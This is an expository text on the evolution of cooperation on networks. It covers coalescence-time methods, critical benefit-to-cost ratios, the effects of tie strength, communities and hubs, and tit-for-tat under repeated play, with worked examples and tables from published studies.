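The star was easy to solve because its leaves are interchangeable. Most real networks lack this symmetry, since one person may have three friends and another forty. Allen and colleagues solved this general case for weak selection. Their method works on any connected network, with ties of equal or unequal strength, and gives both the critical ratio and σ.

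### Tracing strategies backwards

If payoffs have no effect, Ana got her strategy by copying a neighbour, perhaps Mia, the last time she updated. Mia had earlier copied it from one of her own neighbours. Tracing the strategy back through the network gives a random walk, because each neighbour is equally likely to have been the one copied. If ties differ in strength, the walk follows each tie with probability proportional to its strength.

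Now trace two players' strategies at once. When the two walks reach the same player, both strategies have the same source, so the two players must be using the same strategy. The coalescence time of players i and j, written τ_ij, is the expected number of steps until walks that start from them meet. At each step one of the two walkers, picked at random, moves to a neighbour. Therefore

τ_ij = 1 + ½ × (average τ between i's neighbours and j) + ½ × (average τ between i and j's neighbours),

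and τ is 0 between a player and itself. Each pair of players has one such equation, and solving them together gives every coalescence time.

When the process runs forwards from a newcomer at a random position and payoffs have no effect, τ_ij is also the expected number of updates during which i and j use different strategies.

In the five-player network from the first section, Ana, Ben and Mia all know one another, Mia knows Tom, and Tom knows Zoe. Solving its equations gives these times:

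| Pair | Steps apart | Coalescence time |
|---|---|---|
| Tom and Zoe | 1 | 2.65 |
| Ana and Ben | 1 | 2.73 |
| Ana and Mia, or Ben and Mia | 1 | 3.45 |
| Mia and Tom | 1 | 4.92 |
| Mia and Zoe | 2 | 6.59 |
| Ana and Tom, or Ben and Tom | 2 | 6.82 |
| Ana and Zoe, or Ben and Zoe | 3 | 8.08 |

Whichever of Ana's and Ben's walkers moves first, it meets the other with probability ½ and otherwise lands on Mia, so their expected meeting time is 1 + ½ × 3.45, or about 2.73.

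### A cooperator and its rivals two steps away

Under death-birth updating, players compete when they share a neighbour who is updating, so a cooperator's rivals are two steps away. The critical ratio comes from comparing a cooperator's payoff with a rival's.

Choose a starting player with probability proportional to its number of neighbours, which is also its neutral chance of taking over. Take n random steps, and let t_n be the average coalescence time between the start and the end of this walk. If T is the expected time until one strategy takes over, the two players use the same strategy for a time T − t_n. Allen and colleagues show that selection favours cooperation if

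−cT + b(T − t₁) > −c(T − t₂) + b(T − t₃).

The left side is the cooperator's payoff. It pays c the whole time, and it receives b while its neighbour, one step away, also cooperates. The right side is the rival's payoff. The rival pays c only while it cooperates too, and it receives b while its own neighbour cooperates. That neighbour is three steps from the original cooperator. T cancels, which leaves b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂. If t₃ is larger than t₁, the critical ratio is therefore

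(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

Here t₂ measures how much more often the cooperator pays the cost than its rival does, and t₃ − t₁ measures how much more often it has a cooperating neighbour. If t₃ is smaller than t₁, the critical ratio is negative and selection can favour spite. On a star, a walk with an odd number of steps always joins the hub to a leaf, so t₃ = t₁ and the critical ratio is infinite. It stays infinite even if some of the star's ties are stronger than others.

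A two-step walk often returns to its starting point, where the coalescence time is 0. This is why t₂ can be smaller than t₁. For the five players, t₁ is 3.44, t₂ is 2.44 and t₃ is 3.68, so the critical ratio is 2.44/0.244, or 10.0. The general formula for a lone cooperator's chance is

ρ_C = 1/N + (δ/2N)[b(t₃ − t₁) − ct₂],

apart from terms in δ² and higher. With b = 3 and c = 1 it gives 0.2 − 0.17δ, so the game hurts cooperators here, as the single copying step in the first section suggested.

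The same three times give the structure coefficient:

σ = (t₂ + t₃ − t₁)/(t₂ − t₃ + t₁).

It is 1.22 for the five players.

Meng and Masuda (2022), in *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks*, list the times for a regular network as t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3. The difference t₃ − t₁ is N/k − 2, so the critical ratio is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), the exact threshold from the earlier section. On a ring of 100 players, the three times are 99, 98 and 147, and the critical ratio is 98/48, or about 2.04.

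### Why general payoffs need three walks

The donation game can be analysed using only pairs of players because its costs and benefits are additive. In a stag hunt, however, the value of a neighbour's cooperation depends on what the player itself does, so comparing a cooperator with its rival requires knowing how often the cooperator, the rival and the rival's neighbour all cooperate at once.

Zhang and colleagues calculate this from the expected time for three random walks to meet. A network of 100 players has 161,700 triples and 4,950 pairs, so this method involves many more equations than one based on pairs.

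Comparing ρ_C with ρ_D avoids this work. When three players with two strategies do not all agree, they split two against one, so exactly two of the three pairs disagree. The time during which the three do not all agree is therefore half the sum of the times during which each pair disagrees. Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding identity for coalescence times. The pairwise times determine how often three players agree, but not whether they agree on cooperating or on defecting. That distinction matters for whether ρ_C exceeds the neutral fixation probability, but it drops out of ρ_C − ρ_D, which treats the two strategies symmetrically.

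The two questions can have noticeably different answers. A large ceiling fan is a star whose leaves are linked in pairs. In the snowdrift game on this network, a single cooperator is more likely to reach fixation than a neutral mutant when b/c exceeds 1.13. It is more likely to do so than a single defector only when b/c exceeds 1.28, a threshold that follows from the fan's σ of 9/7.

### Strong pairwise ties

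Allen and colleagues find that cooperation does best when each player has one strong tie. Suppose you pick one of your neighbours with probability proportional to tie strength, and that neighbour then picks one of its own neighbours in the same way. Let p be the probability that the neighbour picks you. On large networks where no single player carries too much weight, the critical ratio is approximately 1/p, where p is suitably averaged over the players.

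If everyone has one tie of strength w and k ties of strength 1, the strong partner is your choice with probability w/(w + k) and returns the choice with the same probability. Each weaker partner contributes 1/(w + k)². Adding these up gives p = (w² + k)/(w + k)², so on a large network

(b/c)* = (w + k)²/(w² + k).

With one special tie and three others, the ratio changes as follows:

| Strength of the special tie (w) | Critical ratio |
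|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.57 |
| 5 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 1.64 |
| 30 | 1.21 |

The critical ratio is highest when all four ties are equally strong. Weakening or strengthening the special tie lowers it, because either change concentrates a player's contacts on fewer people. As w grows, partners copy each other so often that they nearly always match. Pairs then compete with pairs, and each member of a cooperating pair earns b − c while members of a defecting pair earn nothing, so the critical ratio approaches 1.

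Strong ties can even rescue the complete network, where selection otherwise favours spite. If each of N players has one partner with a tie of strength w and ties of strength 1 to everyone else, the ratio is

(b/c)* = (w + N − 2)²/((w − 2)² − N).

The critical ratio is positive only if w exceeds √N + 2. For 100 players, the special tie must be more than 12 times as strong as the others. If it is 100 times as strong, the critical ratio is 4.1. Allen and colleagues interpret this as an argument that stable partnerships are important in cooperative societies. The mathematics supports that reading if partners both help and copy each other, but the model does not cover partners who help each other but copy colleagues.

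### Communities

Many populations consist of groups with little contact between them. Allen and colleagues modelled these as islands: everyone on an island has ties of strength 1 with everyone else there, and much weaker ties to people elsewhere. If n islands of equal size hold N players in total, the critical ratio approaches

(N − 2)(N − n)/(Nn − 2N + 2n)

as contact between islands becomes rare. For 100 players, it takes these values:

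| Islands | Players on each | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 2,401 |
| 5 | 20 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.26 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 |

These are the values for regular networks of 100 players in which each player has as many neighbours as an islander has fellow islanders. Dividing a population into groups therefore helps cooperation only by giving each player fewer close contacts, so two large groups are almost as bad for cooperation as one.

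Unequal island sizes are worse for cooperation. For two islands with 100 players in total, the formula of Allen and colleagues gives an infinite ratio when the split is 55 to 45 and about −835 when it is 60 to 40. They proved that equal sizes are at least locally best for two islands, and conjectured that they are best in general.

### How many networks support cooperation

Allen and colleagues checked every connected network of up to seven players with ties of equal strength.

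| Players | Networks | Positive critical ratio | Negative | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| 6 | 112 | 43 | 65 | 4 |
| 7 | 853 | 400 | 450 | 3 |

They also generated 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players from ten standard models. Of these, 71 percent had a positive critical ratio, so a large enough benefit could favour cooperation. Nearly all the rest can favour spite instead. These shares depend on the models and settings sampled, so they are not estimates for real societies.

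In this sample, every positive critical ratio was above the network's mean degree. Cooperation became harder as the mean degree rose, and eventually impossible. But critical ratios varied widely among networks with the same mean degree. An earlier approximation, based on the average number of neighbours that a player's neighbours have, also left a large spread. Even the full list of degrees does not determine the critical ratio, since some six-player networks have identical lists but different ratios.

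### Hubs

Researchers attributed much of the cooperation in early simulations to well-connected players, or hubs. The best-known of these simulations are in Santos and Pacheco's *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* (2005). In a scale-free network, most players have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many. In these simulations, players added up their payoffs, half of them cooperated at the start, and selection was strong. Under these conditions, a hub surrounded by cooperators collects a very large total payoff, so its neighbours copy its strategy. They keep cooperating if the hub cooperates, but if it defects, they defect too and its payoff collapses.

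Exact results for weak selection and a single newcomer give hubs much less credit. An approximation by Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, makes the effect of uneven degrees easy to see. Let k̄ be the mean degree, and let η be the mean of the squared degrees divided by k̄². This is 1 on a regular network and larger when degrees are uneven. For ties of equal strength, their condition simplifies to

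(b/c)* ≈ (N − 2η)/(N/k̄ − 2η).

With 100 players and a mean degree of 4, the ratio is 4.3 if η = 1, 4.6 if η = 2, 5.4 if η = 4 and 9.3 if η = 8. The approximation is exact for regular networks and correctly gives an infinite ratio for the star. In the five-player network, where η is 1.1, it gives 9.3 instead of 10.0.

The approximation assumes that two walkers who start at the same node take equally long to meet again, whichever node it is. Wang and colleagues report agreement of over 95 percent with the exact values on random networks of up to 100 players, with larger errors on the smallest networks. The approximation can be less accurate on real networks. For a social network of 5,253 people in Framingham, Massachusetts, with a mean degree of 6.5, the exact ratio is 7.96. To reproduce that value, η would have to be about 85, as if one person knew more than 4,000 of the others. Something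 besides uneven degrees must therefore be raising the threshold in this network.

Adding payoffs instead of averaging them can hinder or help cooperation, depending on the network. For the five players, it raises the critical ratio from 10.0 to 12.6, according to Allen and colleagues' exact formula for added payoffs. Chowdhury cites a result that certain growing networks can favour cooperation at any b/c above 1 when payoffs are added and selection has a fixed positive strength.

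The simulations in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) help to separate these explanations. They also started with half the players cooperating, but each payoff came from one game with one randomly chosen neighbour, so hubs earned no more than anyone else. On networks of 10,000 players, cooperation was most common on random regular networks and least common on scale-free ones. This fits the finding of Maciejewski and colleagues that averaging payoffs can remove the advantage of uneven networks. The advantage in the early simulations seems to have come from the hubs' larger total payoffs.

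### Adding, removing and strengthening ties

Adding or removing a single tie can greatly change a network's critical ratio. If Ana and Ben stop seeing each other, the critical ratio of the five-player network falls from 10.0 to 3.9. If Mia and Zoe become friends instead, the network becomes a small ceiling fan, with two triangles that share Mia. Its critical ratio is −17, so no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

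Allen and colleagues call such changes "graph surgery". Finding the best tie to cut is slow, because each candidate requires solving all the equations again. To avoid this, Meng and Masuda calculate how fast the critical ratio changes when one tie becomes very slightly stronger or weaker, and use that rate to predict the effect of larger changes.

They tested it on model networks and several measured ones. The last two columns give the correlation between the predicted and actual change in the critical ratio.

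| Measured network | Players | Mean degree | Removing a tie | Adding a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a university karate club | 34 | 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Sociable weavers that shared nest chambers | 42 | 7.2 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Golden-crowned sparrows | 52 | 19.8 | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| Lizards that came within two metres of each other | 60 | 10.6 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Bottlenose dolphins that often associated | 62 | 5.1 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

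Removing a tie usually lowered the critical ratio. Removing 150 ties from the dolphin network, one at a time, raised the ratio in only two cases. Adding ties to that network had mixed effects. On a scale-free network of 100 players, every removal lowered the ratio and every new tie of full strength raised it.

Strengthening an existing tie also usually favoured cooperation. In the dolphin network, doubling the strength of a single tie lowered the critical ratio for 136 of the 159 ties. Removing a tie and strengthening one can both favour cooperation because both concentrate players' contacts, as in the formula for strong pairwise ties. On the scale-free network, however, weakening certain ties by 30 percent raised the ratio, although removing the same ties lowered it.

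A much simpler rule does nearly as well as the shortcut. Meng and Masuda removed five ties, one at a time, from each of six networks, always choosing the tie whose two ends had the most neighbours in total. Their shortcut lowered the critical ratio by only 1 to 5 percent more than this rule did. The six networks included the lizards, 167 employees of a Polish manufacturer who emailed one another (mean degree 38.9) and 202 wild birds that explored the same nest boxes (mean degree 118). A regular network as dense as the bird network has a negative critical ratio. If the birds' ratio is negative too, lowering it makes spite harder and does not help cooperation.

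### Critical ratios of measured networks

The equations for coalescence times take a lot of computation to solve on large networks. For a population of N players, standard elimination takes a number of operations proportional to N⁶, so doubling the population multiplies the operations by 64. Faster matrix methods reduce this to N^4.75, and approximate solvers reduce it much further when players have few neighbours. Allen and colleagues used such a solver on a 2011 laptop and needed 12 seconds for 1,000 players with four neighbours each, and two minutes for 2,000.

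On a computing cluster, they solved three large human networks. The largest has 5,253 people and nearly 14 million pairs.

| Network | Players | Mean degree | Critical ratio | σ | Critical ratio if regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham: family, friends and co-workers in 1971 | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 | 1.29 | 6.5 |
| Facebook friends | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 | 1.04 | 44.6 |
| Co-authors in general relativity and quantum cosmology | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 1.36 | 6.5 |

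The last column gives the threshold from the exact formula for a regular network of the same size and mean degree. The number of neighbours accounts for most of each threshold, and the arrangement of ties adds between 1 and 22 percent.

The definition of a tie matters at least as much. A Facebook friendship takes almost no effort to maintain, and few people have 44 contacts whom they regularly make sacrifices to help and whose behaviour they copy. Counting only close ties would give a sparser network, probably with a much lower threshold. Allen and colleagues found this with Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses. When they counted every recorded association, the networks were dense and behaved like well-mixed populations. When they gave most of the weight to associations that occurred more often than expected by chance, the same herds could support cooperation.

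Iyer and Killingback simulated the donation game on four large measured networks, running each simulation for 10,000 generations and recording the share of cooperators. On both model and measured networks, cooperation gave way to defection at roughly b/c = k̄ − 1.

| Network | Players | Mean degree | Approximate b/c at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors in high-energy theory | 4,786 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
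| Co-authors in astrophysics | 16,910 | 23.2 | 22.2 |
| Facebook users in New Orleans | 12,968 | 47.5 | 46.5 |
| Internet, at the level of autonomous systems | 14,966 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

These values are close to the thresholds for death-birth updating but do not confirm them. The simulated players used pairwise comparison, which never favours cooperation on a regular network under weak selection. The simulations also used stronger selection and started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, so they measure whether cooperation persists rather than whether one cooperator can take over. Why the transition falls so close to the death-birth threshold remains unexplained.

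Iyer and Killingback also varied one feature of scale-free networks at a time. The share of a player's neighbours who were linked to each other made almost no difference to cooperation. Cooperation was more common when hubs tended to be linked to other hubs.

### Giving weak ties to hubs

Because strong pairwise ties help cooperation, Wang and colleagues propose a way to set tie strengths on a network whose links are fixed. They make each tie's strength inversely proportional to the product of its two ends' degrees. This weakens ties between hubs and strengthens ties between players with few neighbours. In the five-player network, Tom and Zoe's tie becomes twice as strong as Ana and Ben's and three times as strong as each of Mia's. The approximate critical ratio falls from 9.3 to 3.0.

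For the karate club, the predicted threshold falls from 7.35 to 3.68. It also falls on all 13 measured networks examined, including email, Facebook, retweet and collaboration networks. Among nearly 30,000 random networks of 100 players, the share that could support cooperation rises from 79 to 87 percent. These predictions all use the approximation, but simulations on four of the random networks show an effect in the same direction.

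With these tie strengths, uneven networks can favour cooperation more than regular ones. When all ties were equal, scale-free networks had the highest thresholds of the four types. Under the new rule, the more uneven networks had lower thresholds than the random regular network, where the rule changes nothing because every player has the same degree. The karate club simulations suggest that this happens because pairs of cooperators form most readily between players with few neighbours, and strengthening those ties protects the pairs. Uneven degrees therefore hinder cooperation mainly when all ties have equal strength.

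Unequally weighted ties can also make cooperation possible under birth-death updating, which never favours it on regular networks. Chowdhury proves that any network of at least six players with a path that visits every player once can be weighted so that weak selection favours cooperation at any b/c above 1.

For example, suppose six players stand in a line, with strong ties between the second and third and between the fourth and fifth, and weak ties elsewhere. The first player can pass its strategy only to the second, but the second passes nearly all copies of its own strategy to the third. The first player therefore rarely loses its strategy, and the second and third keep adopting it. The same happens at the other end, so the line becomes two blocs of three. A bloc of cooperators, who each earn b − c, then competes with a bloc of defectors, who earn nothing.

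This effect is more limited on smaller networks. Chowdhury shows that on a line of five, the critical ratio cannot go below 7 when newcomers appear at random positions. If newcomers arise from copying errors, cooperation never has the advantage on this line, because errors rarely occur at the protected end positions. For random positions, the lower limit is 3/2 on a ring of five and 3 on a ring of four. Approaching any of these limits requires some ties to be vastly stronger than others, so the result shows what is possible in principle but has little bearing on ordinary social networks.

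### Relationships that change over time

All of these calculations assume that ties are fixed. Chowdhury notes that changes in contacts over time can also alter the outcome under imitation updating with added payoffs. Zhang and colleagues keep the links fixed but let the value of each relationship change. If two neighbours both cooperate, their next game has a benefit of b₁; otherwise, it has a smaller benefit, b₂.

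On a scale-free network with c = 1, an unchanging donation game needs a benefit of about 9.9 to favour cooperation. If the benefit is b₁ after mutual cooperation and b₂ = b₁ − 1 otherwise, b₁ only has to exceed 6.8. Switching between benefits of 7 and 6 therefore favours cooperation, although neither benefit would be enough alone. Zhang and colleagues obtain these thresholds by replacing the changing games with a single game that has the same long-run payoffs. In that game, a defector who exploits a cooperator receives b₂, while two cooperators receive b₁ − c each. Reducing b₂ lowers the temptation to defect without changing the reward for mutual cooperation.

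In the snowdrift game, the same rule makes it harder for cooperators to exceed the neutral fixation probability. A lone shoveller also benefits from the cleared road, so reducing b₂ lowers S and T equally. This leaves R − P and S − T unchanged. The σ rule depends only on these two differences, so the comparison between cooperators and defectors stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on five measured networks: 24 Japanese macaques linked by grooming (mean degree 8.6), 30 forked fungus beetles linked by coming within three centimetres of each other (mean degree 12.3), the karate club, the dolphins, and the Davis Southern women network from the 1930s (32 nodes, mean degree 5.6). On each network, changing games lowered the threshold in the donation game and raised it in the snowdrift game. The Davis network is an odd choice because its nodes are 18 women and the 14 social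 events they attended, and its links join women to events, so the calculation treats each event as a player that can cooperate and be copied.

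## Tit-for-tat against defectors on each network

In the one-shot donation game, cooperators help every neighbour, including defectors, who never help back. Tit-for-tat players stop helping a defector after the first round. Tit-for-tat requires the same two players to meet repeatedly, as neighbours on a fixed network do.

Suppose that two neighbours play the donation game m times on average before anyone updates. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007), in *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, start instead from the probability w that another round follows, which gives m = 1/(1 − w). The total payoffs are:

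| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| A tit-for-tat player earns | R = m(b − c) | S = −c |
| A defector earns | T = b | P = 0 |

Two tit-for-tat players help each other in every round. Against a defector, a tit-for-tat player loses c in the first round and then stops helping. The strategy Grim, which cooperates until its partner defects and then always defects, has the same payoffs.

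With b = 3 and c = 1, playing five rounds instead of one raises R from 2 to 10 and leaves the other payoffs at −1, 3 and 0. A player whose partner uses tit-for-tat earns 10 by also using it and 3 by defecting. When m(b − c) exceeds b, each player does best by matching the partner's strategy, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game like the stag hunt.

### Repetition multiplies σ

With these payoffs, the σ rule becomes σm(b − c) − c > b, or

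(σm − 1)b > (σm + 1)c.

If σm is above 1, selection therefore favours tit-for-tat over constant defection when

b/c > (σm + 1)/(σm − 1).

This is the formula for the one-shot critical ratio with σm in place of σ. Only R depends on m, and σ multiplies only R and P. Since P is zero, σ and m appear only as the product σm, so doubling the number of rounds lowers the threshold as much as doubling σ.

One-shot cooperation requires σ above 1, but tit-for-tat requires only σm above 1. Tit-for-tat can therefore succeed on the star and in well-mixed populations, where unconditional cooperators fail however large the benefit. The table compares the thresholds under death-birth updating.

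| Network | σ | Threshold, one round | Threshold, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network, 20 players | 0.9 | never | 1.57 |
| Star | 1 | never | 1.50 |
| Large regular network, k = 4 | 1.67 | 4 | 1.27 |
| Large ring | 3 | 2 | 1.14 |

The network matters much less when players interact repeatedly. By the same formula, repeated play lowers the threshold from 48.5 to 1.47 for the measured Facebook network and from 7.96 to 1.37 for the Framingham network. Playing five rounds on a single star gives the same threshold as playing one round on a ring of very many large stars, where σ is 5.

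In the one-shot game on the star, the benefit cancels because a cooperating hub helps every leaf equally. A tit-for-tat hub helps all its leaves in the first round but only the reciprocating ones afterwards. When this hub updates, each tit-for-tat leaf has earned m(b − c) over m rounds and each defecting leaf has earned b, so the benefit affects which leaf the hub copies.

For a given benefit and cost, the rule also gives the number of rounds that tit-for-tat needs:

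m > (b + c)/(σ(b − c)).

With b = 3 and c = 1, this is 2/σ. Relationships must last more than 2.2 rounds on the complete network of 20 players, 2 on the star and 1.2 on the large regular network. On the large ring, a single round is enough.

Tit-for-tat can also succeed on regular networks under birth-death updating. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* showed that these networks all have the same σ as a complete network of equal size, so with 20 players and five rounds the threshold is 1.57 on each. A large star is less favourable under this rule when players average their payoffs, because σ is only 1/3. No benefit is large enough there unless relationships last more than three rounds, and with five rounds the threshold is 4.

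Repetition cannot help if σ is 0, as it is for two players linked only to each other. A tit-for-tat player never earns more than the defector it plays, so it can get ahead only through games with other tit-for-tat players, and here there are none. On larger networks that favour spite in the one-shot game, repetition can make cooperation possible. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds the same for larger sets of strategies.

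### Beating the rival is easier than beating chance

In the one-shot donation game, beating the rival and beating chance have the same threshold because R + P = S + T. For tit-for-tat against defection, the difference between the two sides is

R + P − S − T = (m − 1)(b − c),

which is positive as soon as players meet more than once. In the condition of Zhang and colleagues for beating chance, the term for triples of players is therefore no longer zero, and the two comparisons have different thresholds.

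In a large well-mixed population, the one-third rule, R + 2S > T + 2P, becomes

b/c > (m + 2)/(m − 1).

With five rounds, a lone tit-for-tat player is more likely to take over the population than a lone defector if b/c is above 1.50, but more likely than a neutral mutant only if b/c is above 1.75. Suppose b = 1.6 and c = 1, so that R = 3, S = −1, T = 1.6 and P = 0. Tit-for-tat players then earn more than defectors when they make up half the population, but less when they make up a third. As in the earlier stag hunt, a lone player of either strategy is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant, but a tit-for-tat player is more likely to do so than a defector.

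The gap is smaller on a large regular network under death-birth updating. With k = 4, the earlier condition for beating chance, which depends on all four payoffs, becomes

25m(b − c) − 23c > 13b.

For five rounds, this gives a threshold of 1.32, compared with 1.27 for beating the rival. On a large ring, both thresholds are 1.14. On a large star, as in a large well-mixed population, the threshold for beating the rival is 1.50 and the other is 1.75.

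### Stability and invasion

Once most players use tit-for-tat, it also matters whether a few defectors can spread among them. In a large well-mixed population they cannot if R > T, which means that b/c must be above m/(m − 1), or 1.25 for five rounds. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2008), in *Evolutionary stability on graphs*, derived the corresponding conditions for large regular networks with at least three neighbours per player:

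| Update rule | Rare defectors cannot spread if |
|---|---|
| Birth-death | (k − 1)R + S > (k − 1)T + P |
| Death-birth | (k² − 1)R + S > (k² − k − 1)T + (k + 1)P |
| Imitation | (k² + 2k − 3)R + 3S > (k² + k − 3)T + (k + 3)P |

Simulations on random regular networks of 10,000 players agreed well with the predictions of the general conditions. The simulations turned 100 random players into mutants and counted the mutants again after five generations. "Rare" here means a small fraction of the population that has had time to form clusters, rather than a single newcomer.

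In *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, the same two researchers compare tit-for-tat with constant defection by five criteria. For five rounds and k = 4, their conditions give these thresholds for b/c:

| Criterion | Well-mixed | Birth-death | Imitation | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare defectors cannot spread | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| A lone defector does worse than chance | 1.38 | 1.43 | 1.29 | 1.24 |
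| Tit-for-tat beats its rival | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| A lone tit-for-tat player beats chance | 1.75 | 1.60 | 1.39 | 1.32 |
| Selection favours tit-for-tat at every frequency | never | 2.00 | 1.63 | 1.50 |

Under death-birth and imitation updating, the network lowers every threshold. Under birth-death and pairwise comparison updating, which give the same values, the network makes tit-for-tat harder to maintain against defectors but easier to establish among them.

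A line of defectors in a population of tit-for-tat players shows why tit-for-tat can become less stable. The defector at the tip of the line and each of its tit-for-tat neighbours have one defecting neighbour and three tit-for-tat neighbours. With b = 1.3, c = 1 and five rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 1.5 each from their interaction, so a tit-for-tat player next to the tip earns 3 × 1.5 − 1 = 3.5, while the defector at the tip earns 3 × 1.3 = 3.9.

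Under birth-death updating on the network, the defector competes directly with the neighbour it has exploited, and it has the higher payoff of the two. In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, the defector would earn 1.3 per game while almost everyone else earned 1.5. Ohtsuki and Nowak point out that weakening a neighbour can benefit a player when the neighbour is also a competitor.

Death-birth updating changes which players compete, and tit-for-tat players earn more than their defecting competitors in both cases. If the exploited tit-for-tat player updates, the defector at the tip competes with tit-for-tat players who have met no defectors and earn 4 × 1.5 = 6. If the defector at the tip updates, its tit-for-tat neighbours, who earn 3.5, compete with the next defector in the line, who earns 2 × 1.3 = 2.6.

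Clustering helps tit-for-tat invade because even rare tit-for-tat players soon have neighbours who reciprocate. With b = 2.1, a player at the tip of a line of tit-for-tat players earns 5.5 from its tit-for-tat neighbour and loses 3 to defectors, for a total of 2.5. The defector next to it earns 2.1. Selection therefore favours tit-for-tat under birth-death updating even when it is rare. In a well-mixed population, a rare tit-for-tat player meets almost only defectors and loses c to each of them, so it can't get ahead however large the benefit is.

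The exact size of these effects comes from Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*. In a large well-mixed population, the replicator equation describes how the share of each strategy changes: it grows in proportion to how far the strategy's payoff exceeds the average. They found that the same equation applies on a large regular network after a correction to the payoffs. One adds an amount H to S and subtracts H from T. Under birth-death updating,

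H = (R + S − T − P)/(k − 2) = [(m − 1)b − (m + 1)c]/(k − 2).

H is positive only if b/c is above (m + 1)/(m − 1), which is 1.50 for five rounds. This is also the threshold for beating the rival. In a well-mixed population, stability requires a ratio of only 1.25, while beating chance requires 1.75. The network makes stability harder because H is negative near 1.25, and it makes invasion easier because H is positive near 1.75. Both thresholds therefore move towards 1.50, and they move further when each player has fewer neighbours.

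Under death-birth updating, the correction is

H = [(k + 1)(R − P) + S − T]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

Payoffs between players of the same strategy now have k + 1 times the weight of payoffs between players of different strategies. With k = 4 and five rounds, H is positive whenever b/c is above 1.08. This threshold is lower than every threshold for the well-mixed population, so the network helps tit-for-tat by all five criteria.

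The size of the advantage depends on how long relationships last. Ohtsuki and Nowak calculate these thresholds for a lone tit-for-tat player to beat chance:

| Expected rounds (m) | Well-mixed | Birth-death, k = 3 | Death-birth, k = 3 | Death-birth, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 28 | 21.25 | 2.67 | 7.21 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.25 | 1.72 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.24 |

Under death-birth updating, having either few neighbours or long relationships is enough to keep the threshold low. When players rarely meet twice, nearly all of the reduction in the threshold comes from the network. After ten rounds, most of it comes from reciprocity, and the network lowers the threshold only slightly.

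These results rely on weak selection and pair approximation. Nakamaru and colleagues had earlier studied rings and square lattices without assuming weak selection. According to Ohtsuki and Nowak, those studies also found that tit-for-tat can invade a population of defectors, and that fewer neighbours and longer relationships help it do so.

### Uneven degrees and the number of rounds

In *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs: Efficient method for weak selection*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2009) developed a way to estimate fixation probabilities on irregular networks. They first simulated copying without payoffs and recorded how many links joined players with the same strategy and how many joined players with different strategies at each stage of a takeover. They then used these counts to calculate the payoffs in any game, so each network needed only one set of simulations.

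The comparison covered random regular, random and scale-free networks of 100 players, with an average of four neighbours each. With R = 1 and P = 0, selection favours cooperation if T < S + σ. Selection favoured cooperation in the widest range of games on the random regular network, followed by the random network and then the scale-free network. The star was less favourable to cooperation than the scale-free network.

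Tit-for-tat fits the same picture. Dividing its payoffs by m(b − c) gives

R = 1, S = −c/(m(b − c)), T = b/(m(b − c)) and P = 0.

As m grows, S and T both approach zero, where selection favours tit-for-tat at any positive σ. With b/c = 1.5, selection favours tit-for-tat over defectors when the game lasts more than 5/σ rounds. This threshold is 3.1 rounds on a regular network of 100 players with k = 4, and 5 on a star. The scale-free network lies between them, so tit-for-tat needs more rounds when degrees are more uneven.

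Fu and colleagues attribute the effect of uneven degrees to the early stage of an invasion. A randomly placed newcomer on a scale-free network usually starts at a poorly connected position, and its strategy is likely to disappear unless it reaches a hub. Fu and colleagues also found that a lone cooperator in the one-shot donation game on a star of 20 players is less likely to take over than it would be by chance, at any benefit and any strength of selection.

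This seems to conflict with the early simulations in which scale-free networks supported a lot of cooperation. Fu and colleagues reproduced part of that effect in the one-shot game with b/c = 2, letting players switch strategy at random in one update in a thousand:

| Scale-free network of 100 players | Weak selection (δ = 0.001) | Strong selection (δ = 0.999) |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of cooperators | 0.495 | 0.123 |
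| Average share while 10 to 90 players cooperate | 0.499 | 0.596 |

Strong selection makes it harder for rare cooperators to become established, but it helps them once they are numerous. The early simulations started with half the players cooperating, so their cooperators never had to spread from small numbers. This explanation concerns unconditional cooperators, and Fu and colleagues tested tit-for-tat only in regular and well-mixed populations.

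In those tests, b/c was 1.5 and each of the 100 players had 4, 8 or 14 neighbours. With more neighbours, a lone tit-for-tat player needed more rounds to take over the population more often than expected by chance. For large populations, the death-birth condition gives thresholds of 3.4, 4.9 and 5.7 rounds, compared with 7 in a well-mixed population.

Having more neighbours made tit-for-tat less likely to take over when relationships were short and more likely when they were long. Fu and colleagues suggest that an established cluster benefits from repeated games with many partners, but part of the explanation is that they add up each player's payoffs from all games. A player with 14 neighbours plays 3.5 times as many games as one with four, which has the same effect as stronger selection.

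Averaging the payoffs removes the reversal. In a large population, the fixation probability of tit-for-tat exceeds 1/N by δ times an amount that the condition of Ohtsuki and colleagues implies. For b = 1.5, c = 1 and 20 rounds, it has these values:

| Neighbours per player | Added payoffs | Averaged payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 12.8 | 1.6 |
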